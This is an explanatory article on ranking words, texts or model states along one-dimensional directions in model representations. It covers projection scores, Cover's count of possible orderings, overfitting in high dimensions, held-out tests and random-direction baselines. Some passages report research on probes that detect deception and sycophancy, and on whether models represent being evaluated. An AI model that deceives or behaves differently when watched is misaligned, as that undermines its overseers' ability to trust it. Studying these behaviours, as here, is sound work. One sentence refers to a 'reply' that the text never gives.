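# Meaningless rankings from one-dimensional projections of model representations

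## What does it mean to rank concepts along a direction in a model?

Ranking concepts along a direction is a common way of reading information out of a language model. The model represents each word or text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A researcher chooses a direction in this space, names it after a quality such as size, gender or truthfulness, and sorts the points by how far they lie along it. Sociologists use such rankings to study stereotypes in large collections of text. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use them to look for deception or emotion. The procedure always produces a ranking, even when the model doesn't represent the named quality, so researchers need other evidence that the ranking is meaningful.

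### Representations and directions

An item's *representation* is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a *word embedding*, the older and simpler kind of representation, each word has one fixed vector, and training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts closer together. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) point out in *The Geometry of Culture* that "doctor" and "lawyer" can end up close together without ever appearing in the same text, because both occur near words like "work" and "job". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) used an embedding trained on Google News articles that gives each word 300 numbers.

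A modern language model computes new representations for each input. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates the vector at every token. Researchers call these intermediate vectors *activations* or hidden states. There is one for every token at every layer, so researchers have to choose which to read. According to Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, the two common choices are the activation at the last token, which can draw on everything before it, and the average over the tokens of a response.

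A *direction*, or *axis*, is another vector in the same space. To place an item *x* on a direction *v*, one takes their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products) and divides by the length of *v*:

score(*x*) = (*x* · *v*) / |*v*|

This is the item's *projection score*, and sorting the items by it gives the ranking.

### Four occupations in three dimensions

Suppose an embedding had only three dimensions, with "she" at (2, 3, 1) and "he" at (1, 1, −1). These are the *seed words*, the words a researcher picks to define the two ends of the axis. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives the direction (1, 2, 2), whose length is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. If "nurse" sits at (2, 1, 2), its score is (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / 3 = 8/3, or about 2.67. The same sum for three more invented vectors gives:

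| Occupation | Vector | Length | Projection score | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| librarian | (6, 2, 3) | 7 | 5.33 | 0.76 |
| nurse | (2, 1, 2) | 3 | 2.67 | 0.89 |
| carpenter | (2, 1, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| captain | (2, −2, −1) | 3 | −1.33 | −0.44 |

From the "she" end to the "he" end, the ranking runs librarian, nurse, carpenter, captain. Subtracting in the other order would reverse it. Zero is not a neutral point here either, since "he" itself scores 0.33, a little further toward the "she" end than "carpenter". In real embeddings, Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found both "male" and "female" on the female side of their gender direction, with "female" further out. They could only guess that phrases like "male nurse" might be the reason.

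The last column shows each score divided by the item's own length, which gives the cosine of the angle between item and axis. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and it ranks the nurse above the librarian, whose vector is more than twice as long but points less directly along the axis. The length of the axis doesn't affect the order, since it divides every score by the same number. Vector length can reflect how common a word is. The study notes *Vector Semantics (Jurafsky Martin)* explain that in representations built from word counts, frequent words have longer vectors, so the raw dot product favours them.

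Papers compute the score differently. *Semantic projection* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a dot product, while *SemAxis* (2018), a method for describing how a particular community uses words, takes the cosine. Bolukbasi and colleagues, like Kozlowski and colleagues, first scale every word vector to length one, so the two measures rank words in the same order.

The *Spearman correlation* is the usual measure of how well two rankings of the same items agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of items and *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks. The dot-product and cosine rankings in the table differ by one swap of neighbours, so Σ*d*² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Of the 24 possible orders of four items, four would agree at least that well with any given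 order, so a correlation of 0.8 on such a short list is weak evidence that the rankings are related.

### Where directions come from

The simplest direction is the difference of two words, as above. Single words can have unrelated meanings ("man" is also an exclamation), so many researchers average over several pairs. Grand and colleagues built their size axis from the nine differences between "large", "big", "huge" and "small", "little", "tiny". Across their features, the nine lines were far from parallel, and the angle between one line and the mean of the other eight averaged 57 degrees. *Guilt by Association* (2026) scores 124 concepts by taking each concept's average cosine with five female words and subtracting its average cosine with five male ones. Algebraically, this also scores concepts along an averaged difference, because averaging cosines amounts to taking the dot product with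 the average of the seed vectors, each scaled to length one.

For activations, the counterpart is a difference of group means, which is the average activation over texts that have a property minus the average over texts that lack it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) gave a model the same unfinished factual statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive, so that whatever the two versions share cancels out. Such axes now take little enough effort to make on demand. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) instructs an AI agent to write 25 pairs of sentences for any concept it needs to measure and compute the mean difference. The agent is told to read the sign of an item's score as the side the item leans toward and the size of the score as how strongly it leans.

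A group mean includes everything that differs systematically between the groups, wanted or not. The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, which may not match the intended concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed it from the differences within ten gender pairs (she–he, mother–father and so on) and found that it accounted for most of the variation among them. Ribeiro and colleagues, who contrast correct with incorrect computer programs, note that the method works only if correctness varies most. If program length or formatting varies more, the component captures that instead and the correctness signal is lost. A principal component also has no natural orientation, so researchers need labelled examples to decide which end is "correct".

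The last common source is a *probe*, a simple model that learns to predict a label from representations. A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the vector, and those weights form a direction. This direction generally differs from the mean difference because a probe gives less weight to directions in which items of the same class already vary a lot. Suppose two classes in a two-dimensional space differ in their means by (2, 1), and within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. The Fisher discriminant, a classical probe, then divides each entry of the mean difference by the corresponding variance, which gives (0.5, 1). An item at (3, 0) ranks above an item at (0, 2) along the mean difference, with dot products of 6 and 2, but below it along the discriminant, with 1.5 and 2. The order reverses even though both directions come from the same data and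 have the same name.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a mean difference and a probe are different kinds of object, though they share a format. A mean difference is a displacement between points, while a probe is a rule for turning a point into a number. Stretching one coordinate of the space tenfold makes the matching entry of the mean difference ten times larger, but the probe's weight has to shrink tenfold to keep its scores unchanged. Projection scores along the mean difference do change, because that coordinate now contributes a hundred times as much to them. A ranking along a mean difference therefore depends on the scale of each coordinate, and one outsized coordinate can dominate it. *Don't Ask* (2026), which builds directions for states such as wellbeing, divides by the variance for this reason. Without that step,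 in a model with one such coordinate, the separation between the high and low ends collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

### Who ranks what

Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the names of occupations onto the direction she − he. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" were at one end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "protege" were at the other. Ten crowd workers rated each occupation for gender stereotype, and the Spearman correlation between the projections and their ratings was 0.51. Bolukbasi and colleagues treat this as a strong correlation, but it still allows many occupations to be out of place. A second embedding, made by another algorithm from web pages, gave a similar order (0.81). This suggests that the order isn't an accident of one algorithm or one collection of text, but the two embeddings could share an error if both kinds of text have the same quirks.

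Grand and colleagues ranked animals by size and by danger, among many other pairings of a category with a feature. Dolphins and alligators should land close together on the size scale and far apart on the danger scale, and a single measure of overall similarity cannot show both. Kozlowski and colleagues used axes for gender, race and class to ask, for instance, whether "opera" is more masculine or more upper-class than "jazz".

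With language models, the ranked items are more often whole texts or states of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues rank candidate programs by how likely they are to be correct, and Bajwa and Poesio score text for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). *The Assistant Axis* (2026) places a model's persona on a line with its default assistant character at one end.

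Much of this work relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it. The hypothesis fails for some features. For example, several models represent the days of the week as a circle. Projecting the circle onto a line still yields an order, but that order puts days from opposite sides of the circle next to each other. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

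### Three claims behind a ranking

People use rankings of this kind to support three different claims, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

The *geometric claim* is that the items have different scores along this direction. Anyone with the vectors can check it by arithmetic, and it is almost always true. *Word Embeddings and Human Knowledge*, a tutorial on the method, gives the example of an axis from "movies" to "books". This axis is mathematically valid, but it may not arrange other words sensibly.

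The *conceptual claim* is that the items differ in the quality that gives the axis its name. Bolukbasi and colleagues supply a case where this comes apart from the geometry. They projected occupations onto softball − football, and the five nearest the softball end were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Pitcher belongs there. For the others, the researchers estimated how much of each word's similarity to "softball" disappears once the gender direction is removed from both vectors. The answer was 67% for receptionist, 35% for waitress and about zero for pitcher. Part of what looks like a ranking by sport is a ranking by gender. (For bookkeeper the figure is only 20%, which leaves most of its similarity to softball unexplained.)

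Directions for mental states have the same problem. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) computed mean differences for six such concepts and found that one shared component accounted for at least 68% of the variation among them in every model. The paper interprets this component as a signal that the prompt has been modified. If so, ranking prompts along any of the six directions would mostly separate altered prompts from unaltered ones, whatever concept the direction was named after. Probe weights for the same six concepts were nearly perpendicular to one another, which the paper takes as a sign of distinct structure. That inference needs care because even unrelated directions tend to be nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions.

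The *causal claim* is that the model uses the difference, so that moving an activation along the direction would change the output. Researchers test this by *steering*: they add the direction to the activations while the model runs. A good ranking does not establish the causal claim, because a direction can predict a label from variation that merely accompanies the concept. The standard score for a detector, AUROC, is the probability that a random example with the property outranks a random example without it, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions running from a discriminant to the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In all six cases, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. Which kind of direction is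 better for each task can depend on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio found that probes detected better and mean differences steered better for deception and high stakes, but the reverse for sycophancy.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) bears on all three claims. The researchers used stories about characters feeling 171 different emotions to compute a direction for each emotion in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first principal component of these directions orders the emotions from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which is the geometric claim. For the 45 emotions that a study of human ratings also covered, positions on the component correlated at 0.81 with how pleasant people found each emotion. This supports the conceptual claim, although the researchers expected that a simple embedding of the same stories might show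 similar structure. To test the causal claim, they steered the model with single-emotion directions on some of the activities it was choosing between. The "blissful" direction made it choose those activities more often, and the "hostile" direction made it choose them less often. The experiment did not steer along the fear-to-joy component, so it gives only indirect evidence that the component itself has a causal role.

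## Why does every direction give a ranking, and how many rankings are possible?

Every direction gives a ranking because projection gives each item a numerical score, and sorting the scores ranks the items. This works as well for occupations projected onto a direction made of 300 random numbers as for occupations projected onto she − he. Only an exact tie could leave the ranking incomplete, and ties practically never happen with vectors of decimal numbers.

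If changing the direction could produce only a few orders, it would be remarkable to find a direction that reproduces a particular one. Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, counted the possible orders exactly. In Cover's example, an art judge ranks *n* paintings, each described by *d* numerical attributes. The judge gives every attribute a weight, which may be negative, and ranks the paintings by their weighted totals. The list of weights is a direction and each total is a dot product, so the judge's possible rankings are the possible rankings of *n* items in *d* dimensions.

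### Cover's theorem

The theorem applies to points in *general position*, which Cover defines as no three points on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the dimension of the space. This definition is slightly too weak for the theorem. The corners of a parallelogram satisfy it, but they allow only 8 rankings instead of the theorem's 12 because opposite sides are parallel. Smith (2014), in *D-dimensional orderings and Stirling numbers*, avoids the problem by ruling out all such exact coincidences among the coordinates, which are very unlikely in real embeddings.

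Write Q(*n*, *d*) for the number of rankings. Then

Q(*n*+1, *d*) = Q(*n*, *d*) + *n* · Q(*n*, *d*−1)

with Q(2, *d*) = Q(*n*, 1) = 2. The starting values are 2 because two items have only two orders, and because one can read points on a line only from the left or from the right.

The proof starts from the directions along which two items *i* and *j* tie. These are the directions perpendicular to the difference of their vectors, and they form a hyperplane, a flat slice through the origin with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Item *i* ranks above *j* on one side of the hyperplane and below *j* on the other. Every pair of items has such a hyperplane, and together the hyperplanes cut the space of directions into wedge-shaped regions. All directions inside a region give the same ranking, because no pair changes order there. Directions in different regions order at least one pair differently,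 so the number of possible rankings equals the number of regions.

Adding one more item creates *n* new hyperplanes, one for each pair it forms with an old item. Each new hyperplane is a space of *d*−1 dimensions, and the old hyperplanes cut it into Q(*n*, *d*−1) pieces. Wherever the new item ties with both *i* and *k*, those two also tie with each other, so two new hyperplanes can meet only on an old boundary. The pieces therefore don't cross inside an old region, so each one splits a region in two and the total grows by *n* · Q(*n*, *d*−1).

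In the plane, three points have Q(3, 2) = 2 + 2×2 = 6 rankings, which is every possible order. Four points have 6 + 3×2 = 12 of the 24 orders, and five points have 12 + 4×2 = 20 of 120. In three dimensions, four points have all 24 orders, and five points have Q(5, 3) = 24 + 4×12 = 72 of 120. In four dimensions, five points have all Q(5, 4) = 24 + 4×24 = 120 orders.

| Items | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | All orders |
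|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 20 | 72 | 120 | 120 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 172 | 480 | 720 |

(The entry OEIS's *A087644*, in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists half of each count, since every ranking has a reverse.)

Smith gives closed formulas for small dimensions. In two dimensions, *n* items have *n*(*n*−1) rankings, because each pair swaps order twice as the direction turns through a full circle. Fifty items have 2,450 rankings in two dimensions and 1,460,202 in three, both tiny fractions of the roughly 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders.

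### Items that cannot come first

When there are few dimensions, the layout of the points determines which rankings are possible. Cover compares two sets of four points in a plane. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, each one ranks first along some direction. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, it never ranks first or last, because its score is always a weighted average of the corners' scores and so falls between the highest and lowest of them. Both layouts allow 12 rankings. For the triangle, these are the six orders of the corners, each with the inner point in second or third place.

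Language models rank tokens this way when they choose the next one. The final layer takes the dot product of the current activation with a weight vector for each token in the vocabulary, so the activation acts as a direction that ranks the tokens. *Stolen Probability* (2020) proves that a word can never score higher than every other word if its vector lies inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex shape that contains them all). Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 language and translation models for tokens that can never come first. They found them in only 13 models, all of them translation models, and most of these tokens were rare and noisy. Such vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, while the vectors have roughly a thousand dimensions or fewer, so most complete rankings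 are impossible, but almost any single token can still come first.

### Enough dimensions for any order

The restriction disappears once *d* is at least *n*−1. Then Q(*n*, *d*) = *n*!, and each possible order has a direction that produces it. Fifty occupations need 49 dimensions for this, and the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues used has 300. One direction in it sorts the occupations by salary, another by the number of letters in their names, and another in a randomly drawn order.

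Cover's paper also shows how the share of possible orders shrinks when the dimension is just below this threshold. The share equals the probability of getting at most *d*−1 tails when tossing *n*−2 coins whose chances of landing heads are 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/*n*. For four points in the plane, there are two coins, and both land tails with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, so half of the 24 orders are possible. For fifty items, the formula gives 96% of all orders in 48 dimensions, 59% in 46 and under 1% in 40.

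Linear algebra gives a stronger result that covers the scores as well as their order. If the item vectors are the rows of a matrix *X* and the desired scores form a list *y*, the direction *w* has to satisfy *Xw* = *y*. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) points out that this system has a solution for every *y* if no row is a linear combination of the others, which requires *d* ≥ *n*. When *d* exceeds *n*, it has infinitely many. A ranking needs one dimension fewer because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the order, so only the *n*−1 differences from one chosen item matter.

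It is easy to find a direction that puts the four invented occupations from the previous section in alphabetical order with equal gaps. Their vectors were librarian (6, 2, 3), nurse (2, 1, 2), carpenter (2, 1, −2) and captain (2, −2, −1). Subtracting the nurse's vector from the other three and solving three equations gives the direction (1, −1, −1). The dot products are 5 for captain, 3 for carpenter, 1 for librarian and −1 for nurse. The vectors contain no information about spelling. The fit is exact because the direction has three free weights and there are three differences to match.

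Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, found the same thing with real words. They used an embedding with 300 numbers per word and the human ratings that Grand and colleagues had collected, mostly for lists of about 50 words. For every pairing of a category with a feature, they found a direction that fitted the ratings perfectly. When they scrambled the ratings among the words and fitted again, the fit was still perfect in every case. So when there are more dimensions than items, a perfect match on the items used to find a direction is no evidence that the direction captures the feature.

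Yes-or-no labels are even easier to fit than rankings. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof of Cover's result on dividing points into two classes with a flat boundary through the origin. In *d* dimensions, every division of *n* points is possible when *n* is at most *d*, and exactly half are possible when *n* = 2*d*. So in 300 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate the yeses from the noes for half of all possible labellings of 600 words.

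Some current work still trains probes on fewer examples than the representations have dimensions. *Before the Choice* (2026), which looks for signs that a language model represents options before choosing one, trained its original probe on 2,625 examples with 5,376 dimensions each. It lists overfitting among its limitations.

### Axes fixed in advance

Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the she − he direction from two words, without using the occupations or their stereotype ratings, so the direction was not fitted to either. A direction fixed this way gives only one ranking, however many dimensions the space has, and that ranking can turn out to be wrong.

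Some of these rankings match human ratings. Erk and Apidianaki scored fixed seed-word axes by the share of word pairs that they put in the same order as the human ratings, so guessing gives about 0.5. The gender axis scored 0.85 on professions, while the speed axis on sports and the cost axis on US states each scored 0.46. Since the method sometimes does no better than guessing, its high score on professions is some evidence that the gender ranking is meaningful.

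The reply is right, so agreement between a fixed axis and independent ratings does not come from fitting the axis to those ratings. It could still come from chance, which is easier to assess. If all orders of fifty items were equally likely, the Spearman correlation with a given order would average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14, and a correlation of 0.5 would be very rare. This calculation probably overstates the evidence for the axis, because words with similar vectors move up and down the ranking together, so fifty words behave like a smaller number of independent ones.

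Fixing an axis in advance doesn't show that its name is right. The softball − football axis was fixed in advance, and it ranked occupations partly by gender. The reply also holds only if the researcher chose everything beforehand, including the seed words and the layer. Someone who tries twenty axes and reports the best one has done some fitting, though far less than someone with 300 free weights. They must correct for the number of attempts.

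### Held-out items

A researcher can test a fitted direction in the same way by holding out some items. For example, they might fit a direction to the ratings of forty occupations and then project ten others onto it. Some direction would order all fifty correctly, but the fitting procedure cannot use the last ten ratings to find it. Like she − he, the fitted direction is chosen without reference to those ten ratings.

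Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, call an image model rankable for an attribute such as age if a set of images falls in the right order along some direction. Almost any model with enough dimensions would satisfy the literal definition for any attribute, even a random one. In practice, the researchers fit the direction on one set of images and measure the Spearman correlation on another. For age in one collection of face photographs, the correlation averaged 0.861 over seven models. The same procedure on untrained copies of the models gave 0.266. A direction drawn between two photographs from opposite ends of the age range, which leaves very little room for fitting, still reached about 0.75.

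On Erk and Apidianaki's short word lists, directions that fit the training words perfectly averaged 0.54 on held-out words, against 0.49 for random scores and 0.64 for the fixed seed axes. For professions and gender, fitting gave 0.56 and the seed axis gave 0.85. Combining seeds and ratings raised the average to 0.80, but this overstates how well the method orders held-out words, because about nine in ten of the compared pairs consist of a held-out word and a training word. If the training words are already in the right order, placing every held-out word in the middle of them gets about three quarters of those pairs right.

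A model that fits its training labels perfectly can do well or badly on new data. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model exactly to the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits, and it misread only 1.2% of new digits. They also trained image networks on random labels. These networks fitted their labels perfectly or nearly so, but performed at chance on new images.

How much a held-out test shows depends on how the held-out items differ from the training items. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted probes that predict a place's coordinates from a model's activations. They saw that a model might represent only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's location from the training labels and put an unseen French town roughly in France. To check for this, they held out whole countries, states or decades. Holding out different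 items can change the result a great deal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) notes that Gurnee and Tegmark's New York City probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs missing from the training data.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) checks the order inside each group by subtracting the group averages from both the predictions and the true values, then correlating what remains. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, every representation he tried did poorly at ordering places within countries and people within centuries. Data from new sources is another hard test. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that grade language learners' proficiency from their writing lost 37.9% of their performance on texts from other collections.

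Good performance on new items can rule out that the ranking is just a product of the researcher's fitting, but it doesn't show that the model learned the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed a transformed version of two hidden numbers through a network with random, untrained weights. Once the network had about 100 outputs, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly. The information was already in the input, and a large enough set of random features made it readable along a direction.

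## What does a comparison with random directions show?

A comparison with random directions shows whether a direction named for a concept does better than directions chosen without regard to that concept. Researchers need this comparison because random directions can look meaningful too. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) ranked images by the activation of a single unit (one number in the representation), then along random directions, and looked at the top images in each ranking. For handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and the top images along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. A network trained on photographs gave similar results. They concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting a representation.

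*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that Bau and colleagues disagreed in 2017, finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. Both findings can be true. A trained network tends to place similar images close together, so the images at the far end of almost any direction will have something in common. A direction is less likely to match a concept that someone named beforehand. A few coherent items at the top of a ranking are therefore weak evidence that the ranking is meaningful, and researchers need a numerical score that they can also compute for random directions.

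### Drawing a random direction

To draw an isotropic random direction in *d* dimensions, one draws *d* independent numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then divides the resulting vector *z* by its length. The probability density of *z* is proportional to exp(−|*z*|²/2), which depends only on the vector's length, so every orientation is equally likely. Drawing the numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 would make directions toward the corners of a cube more likely.

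A random direction in a space with many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand. If the space is rotated so that the fixed direction becomes the first coordinate axis, the cosine between the two directions is the first entry of the random unit vector. The squares of the vector's *d* entries add up to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/*d*. The entry itself averages zero, so its standard deviation is 1/√*d*, which is 0.058 for *d* = 300 and 0.016 for *d* = 4,096. With 4,096 dimensions, about 95% of random directions have a cosine between −0.03 and 0.03 with any given concept direction.

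### Why the average is uninformative

Random directions have a mean AUROC (the chance that an example with the property outranks one without it) of 0.5 and a mean Spearman correlation of 0 for any data, so only the spread around the mean is informative. The means are fixed because *v* and −*v* are equally likely draws and give opposite rankings. An AUROC of 0.8 along *v* becomes 0.2 along −*v*, and a correlation of 0.6 becomes −0.6. The mean AUROC would be 0.5 even if half of the directions ranked every example with the property above every example without it and the other half did the reverse.

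Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared random directions with a probe that tests whether language models distinguish tests from ordinary use. The probe's direction is the mean difference in representations over 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. In each of six models, this direction separated real chat messages from honesty-benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, and Heidari and colleagues take this to confirm that the separation is specific to their direction.

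The ten random directions scored in a narrow band around 0.5, which makes it unlikely that an arbitrary direction would reach 0.7. Their average of 0.5 is not evidence, because symmetry guarantees it. A fully fair comparison would also pick the best layer for each random direction. Even then, the direction being tested might track some other difference between chat messages and benchmark questions.

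A second analysis in the same paper uses the extremes of the random results instead of their average. For each prompt, the researchers compared the projection score with another model's rating of how openly the response showed awareness of being tested. They took the largest absolute Spearman correlation across all layers and compared it with the peak for random directions. In four of the six models, random directions had the higher peak. The largest correlation for the real direction was 0.188, compared with 0.134 for random directions in the same model. If the researchers had compared the six correlations with the random average of about zero, all of them would have looked like findings.

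Testing concept directions against random ones goes back to TCAV, a method for image classifiers that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The concept's direction comes from a linear probe trained to separate images of the concept, such as stripes, from random images. The TCAV score is the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along this direction raises the network's score for that class. Because a random set of images also produces a direction, Kim and colleagues typically train 500 directions per concept, each with a new batch of random images, and use a t-test to check whether the mean TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the concept's scores with those of directions trained to separate two random sets of images.

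The t-test is too easy to pass because it compares means. The 500 directions share the same concept images, so they resemble one another and give similar scores. Almost any direction's score differs somewhat from 0.5, and with 500 similar scores even a small difference becomes statistically significant. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried the test on pairs that they expected to be unrelated, such as colour and aprons or texture and great white sharks, and found a significant relation every time.

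For texture and sharks, Pfau and colleagues also compared each TCAV score with the spread of scores from random unit vectors, and 80% of the results were still significant. With directions trained on shuffled labels, the figure was 60%. When they replaced the TCAV score with their own measure of sensitivity, the figures fell to 40% with random unit vectors and 13% with shuffled labels. Random unit vectors were therefore the more lenient baseline with both measures. Some of the significant results may be correct, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks.

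### When one direction dominates

Isotropic random directions can be a poor baseline because representations usually vary much more along some directions than along others. This condition is called anisotropy. Suppose a representation has 300 uncorrelated coordinates, one with variance 10,000 and the others with variance 1. The variance of the projection scores along a unit-length direction *v* is

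Σ *v*ᵢ² σᵢ²

where σᵢ² is the variance of coordinate *i*. Each *v*ᵢ² averages 1/300, so the large coordinate contributes about 33 on average and the other 299 together contribute about 1. For 72% of random directions, the scores have a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, with the large coordinate alone. Most random directions therefore give nearly the same ranking or its reverse.

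Even perpendicular directions can give nearly the same ranking. Suppose the representations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances 10,000 and 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but the scores along them correlate at 0.9998. A small cosine between two directions implies unrelated rankings only if the representations vary about equally in every direction.

Anisotropy also changes how high an AUROC must be to count as a good result. Suppose two groups of texts differ by one standard deviation on the large coordinate and not at all on the others. If the values are normally distributed, nearly three quarters of random directions have an AUROC above 0.73 or below 0.27. The mean AUROC of random directions is still 0.5, but a named direction with an AUROC of 0.75 would be unremarkable.

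Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates in four language models and called them rogue dimensions. They measured the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen tokens, which would be near zero if the activations pointed equally in all directions. In one layer of the model XLNet, the average was 0.98, and one of the 768 coordinates accounted for more than 99% of it. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08.

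A large average alone does not affect a ranking by dot product, because it adds the same amount to every score. The ranking depends on how much the coordinate varies, so Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the top coordinate and checked how well the remaining ones predicted the original similarities. The remaining coordinates explained less than 3% of the variance in XLNet's final layer, but about 99% in the word embeddings Word2Vec and GloVe. Isotropic directions therefore seem to be a fairer baseline for older word embeddings than for activations.

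The rogue dimensions were related to a token's position and to punctuation, so a ranking they dominate may have little to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought the similarities closer to human judgments. But it doesn't remove correlations between coordinates, so a dominant direction spread over many coordinates can remain.

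Newer models have similar outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual at a single token position and change little between inputs. It also mentions a 1.4-billion-parameter model that another team trained without the usual outliers by changing the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Changing the architecture worked less well in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), where small models had a separate channel for the information that determines their output, and the outliers reappeared inside that channel at the first token.

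An outlier at the first token should have little effect on a ranking based on last-token activations, but it could distort one based on averages over all tokens. An outlier of 1,000 adds 20 to the average over a text of 50 tokens but only 10 over a text of 100 tokens, so the scores would depend partly on text length.

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, measured the variance of activations in eight open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the largest coordinate had about 9% of the total variance and the top five had 19%, which is far less extreme than the invented example. But the direction with the most variance need not line up with a coordinate, and in the middle layers of all eight models, essentially all the variance lay along one direction. The researchers pooled activations from many token positions,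 so this direction may partly separate outlier tokens from the rest.

### Random directions that share the data's geometry

A more demanding baseline uses random directions that follow the shape of the data. One way to draw them is to give each of the top *k* principal components a random normal weight, add the weighted components and scale the result to length one. This excludes directions along which the representations hardly vary. If the named direction also lies in the span of these components, its cosine with a random one has a standard deviation of 1/√*k*, or 0.35 for eight components.

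*Covariance-matched* directions have no such cutoff. The covariance of a set of activations measures how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) draw two random vectors from a normal distribution with the covariance of real activations and subtract one from the other. They also subtract pairs of real activations, which requires no assumption about the distribution's shape. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) treats random differences of activations as its most stringent baseline, because they differ from a concept direction only in that no concept links the pairs. In the example with 300 coordinates, 99.7% of covariance-matched directions would give scores whose correlation with the large coordinate exceeds 0.9 in absolute value, compared with 72% of isotropic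 directions.

The choice of baseline can overturn a finding. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions. An earlier study found that replacing GPT-2's activations with these approximations changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activations equally far in isotropic random directions. This seemed to be a defect of the autoencoders. When Lee and Heimersheim repeated the comparison with covariance-matched directions, most of the gap disappeared, although the result varied between layers.

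Covariance-matched directions are not the stricter test for every concept, because some concepts may lie where the data vary little. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, extracted directions for 27 concepts from 17 models and compared them with the directions along which the models' output vectors, one per vocabulary token, vary most. The concept directions lay more in the low-variance directions than random ones did. If the same is true of activation variance, covariance-matched draws would seldom resemble a concept direction, so they could not show whether another low-variance direction would do just as well.

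Acharya and colleagues tested a method that rescales a model's representation space by its variances before carrying concept directions from one language to another. As a control, they kept the variances but assigned them to random directions. The real version beat a simpler method in 50.3% of cases, and the randomised version beat it in 51.0%, so the particular directions made no detectable difference.

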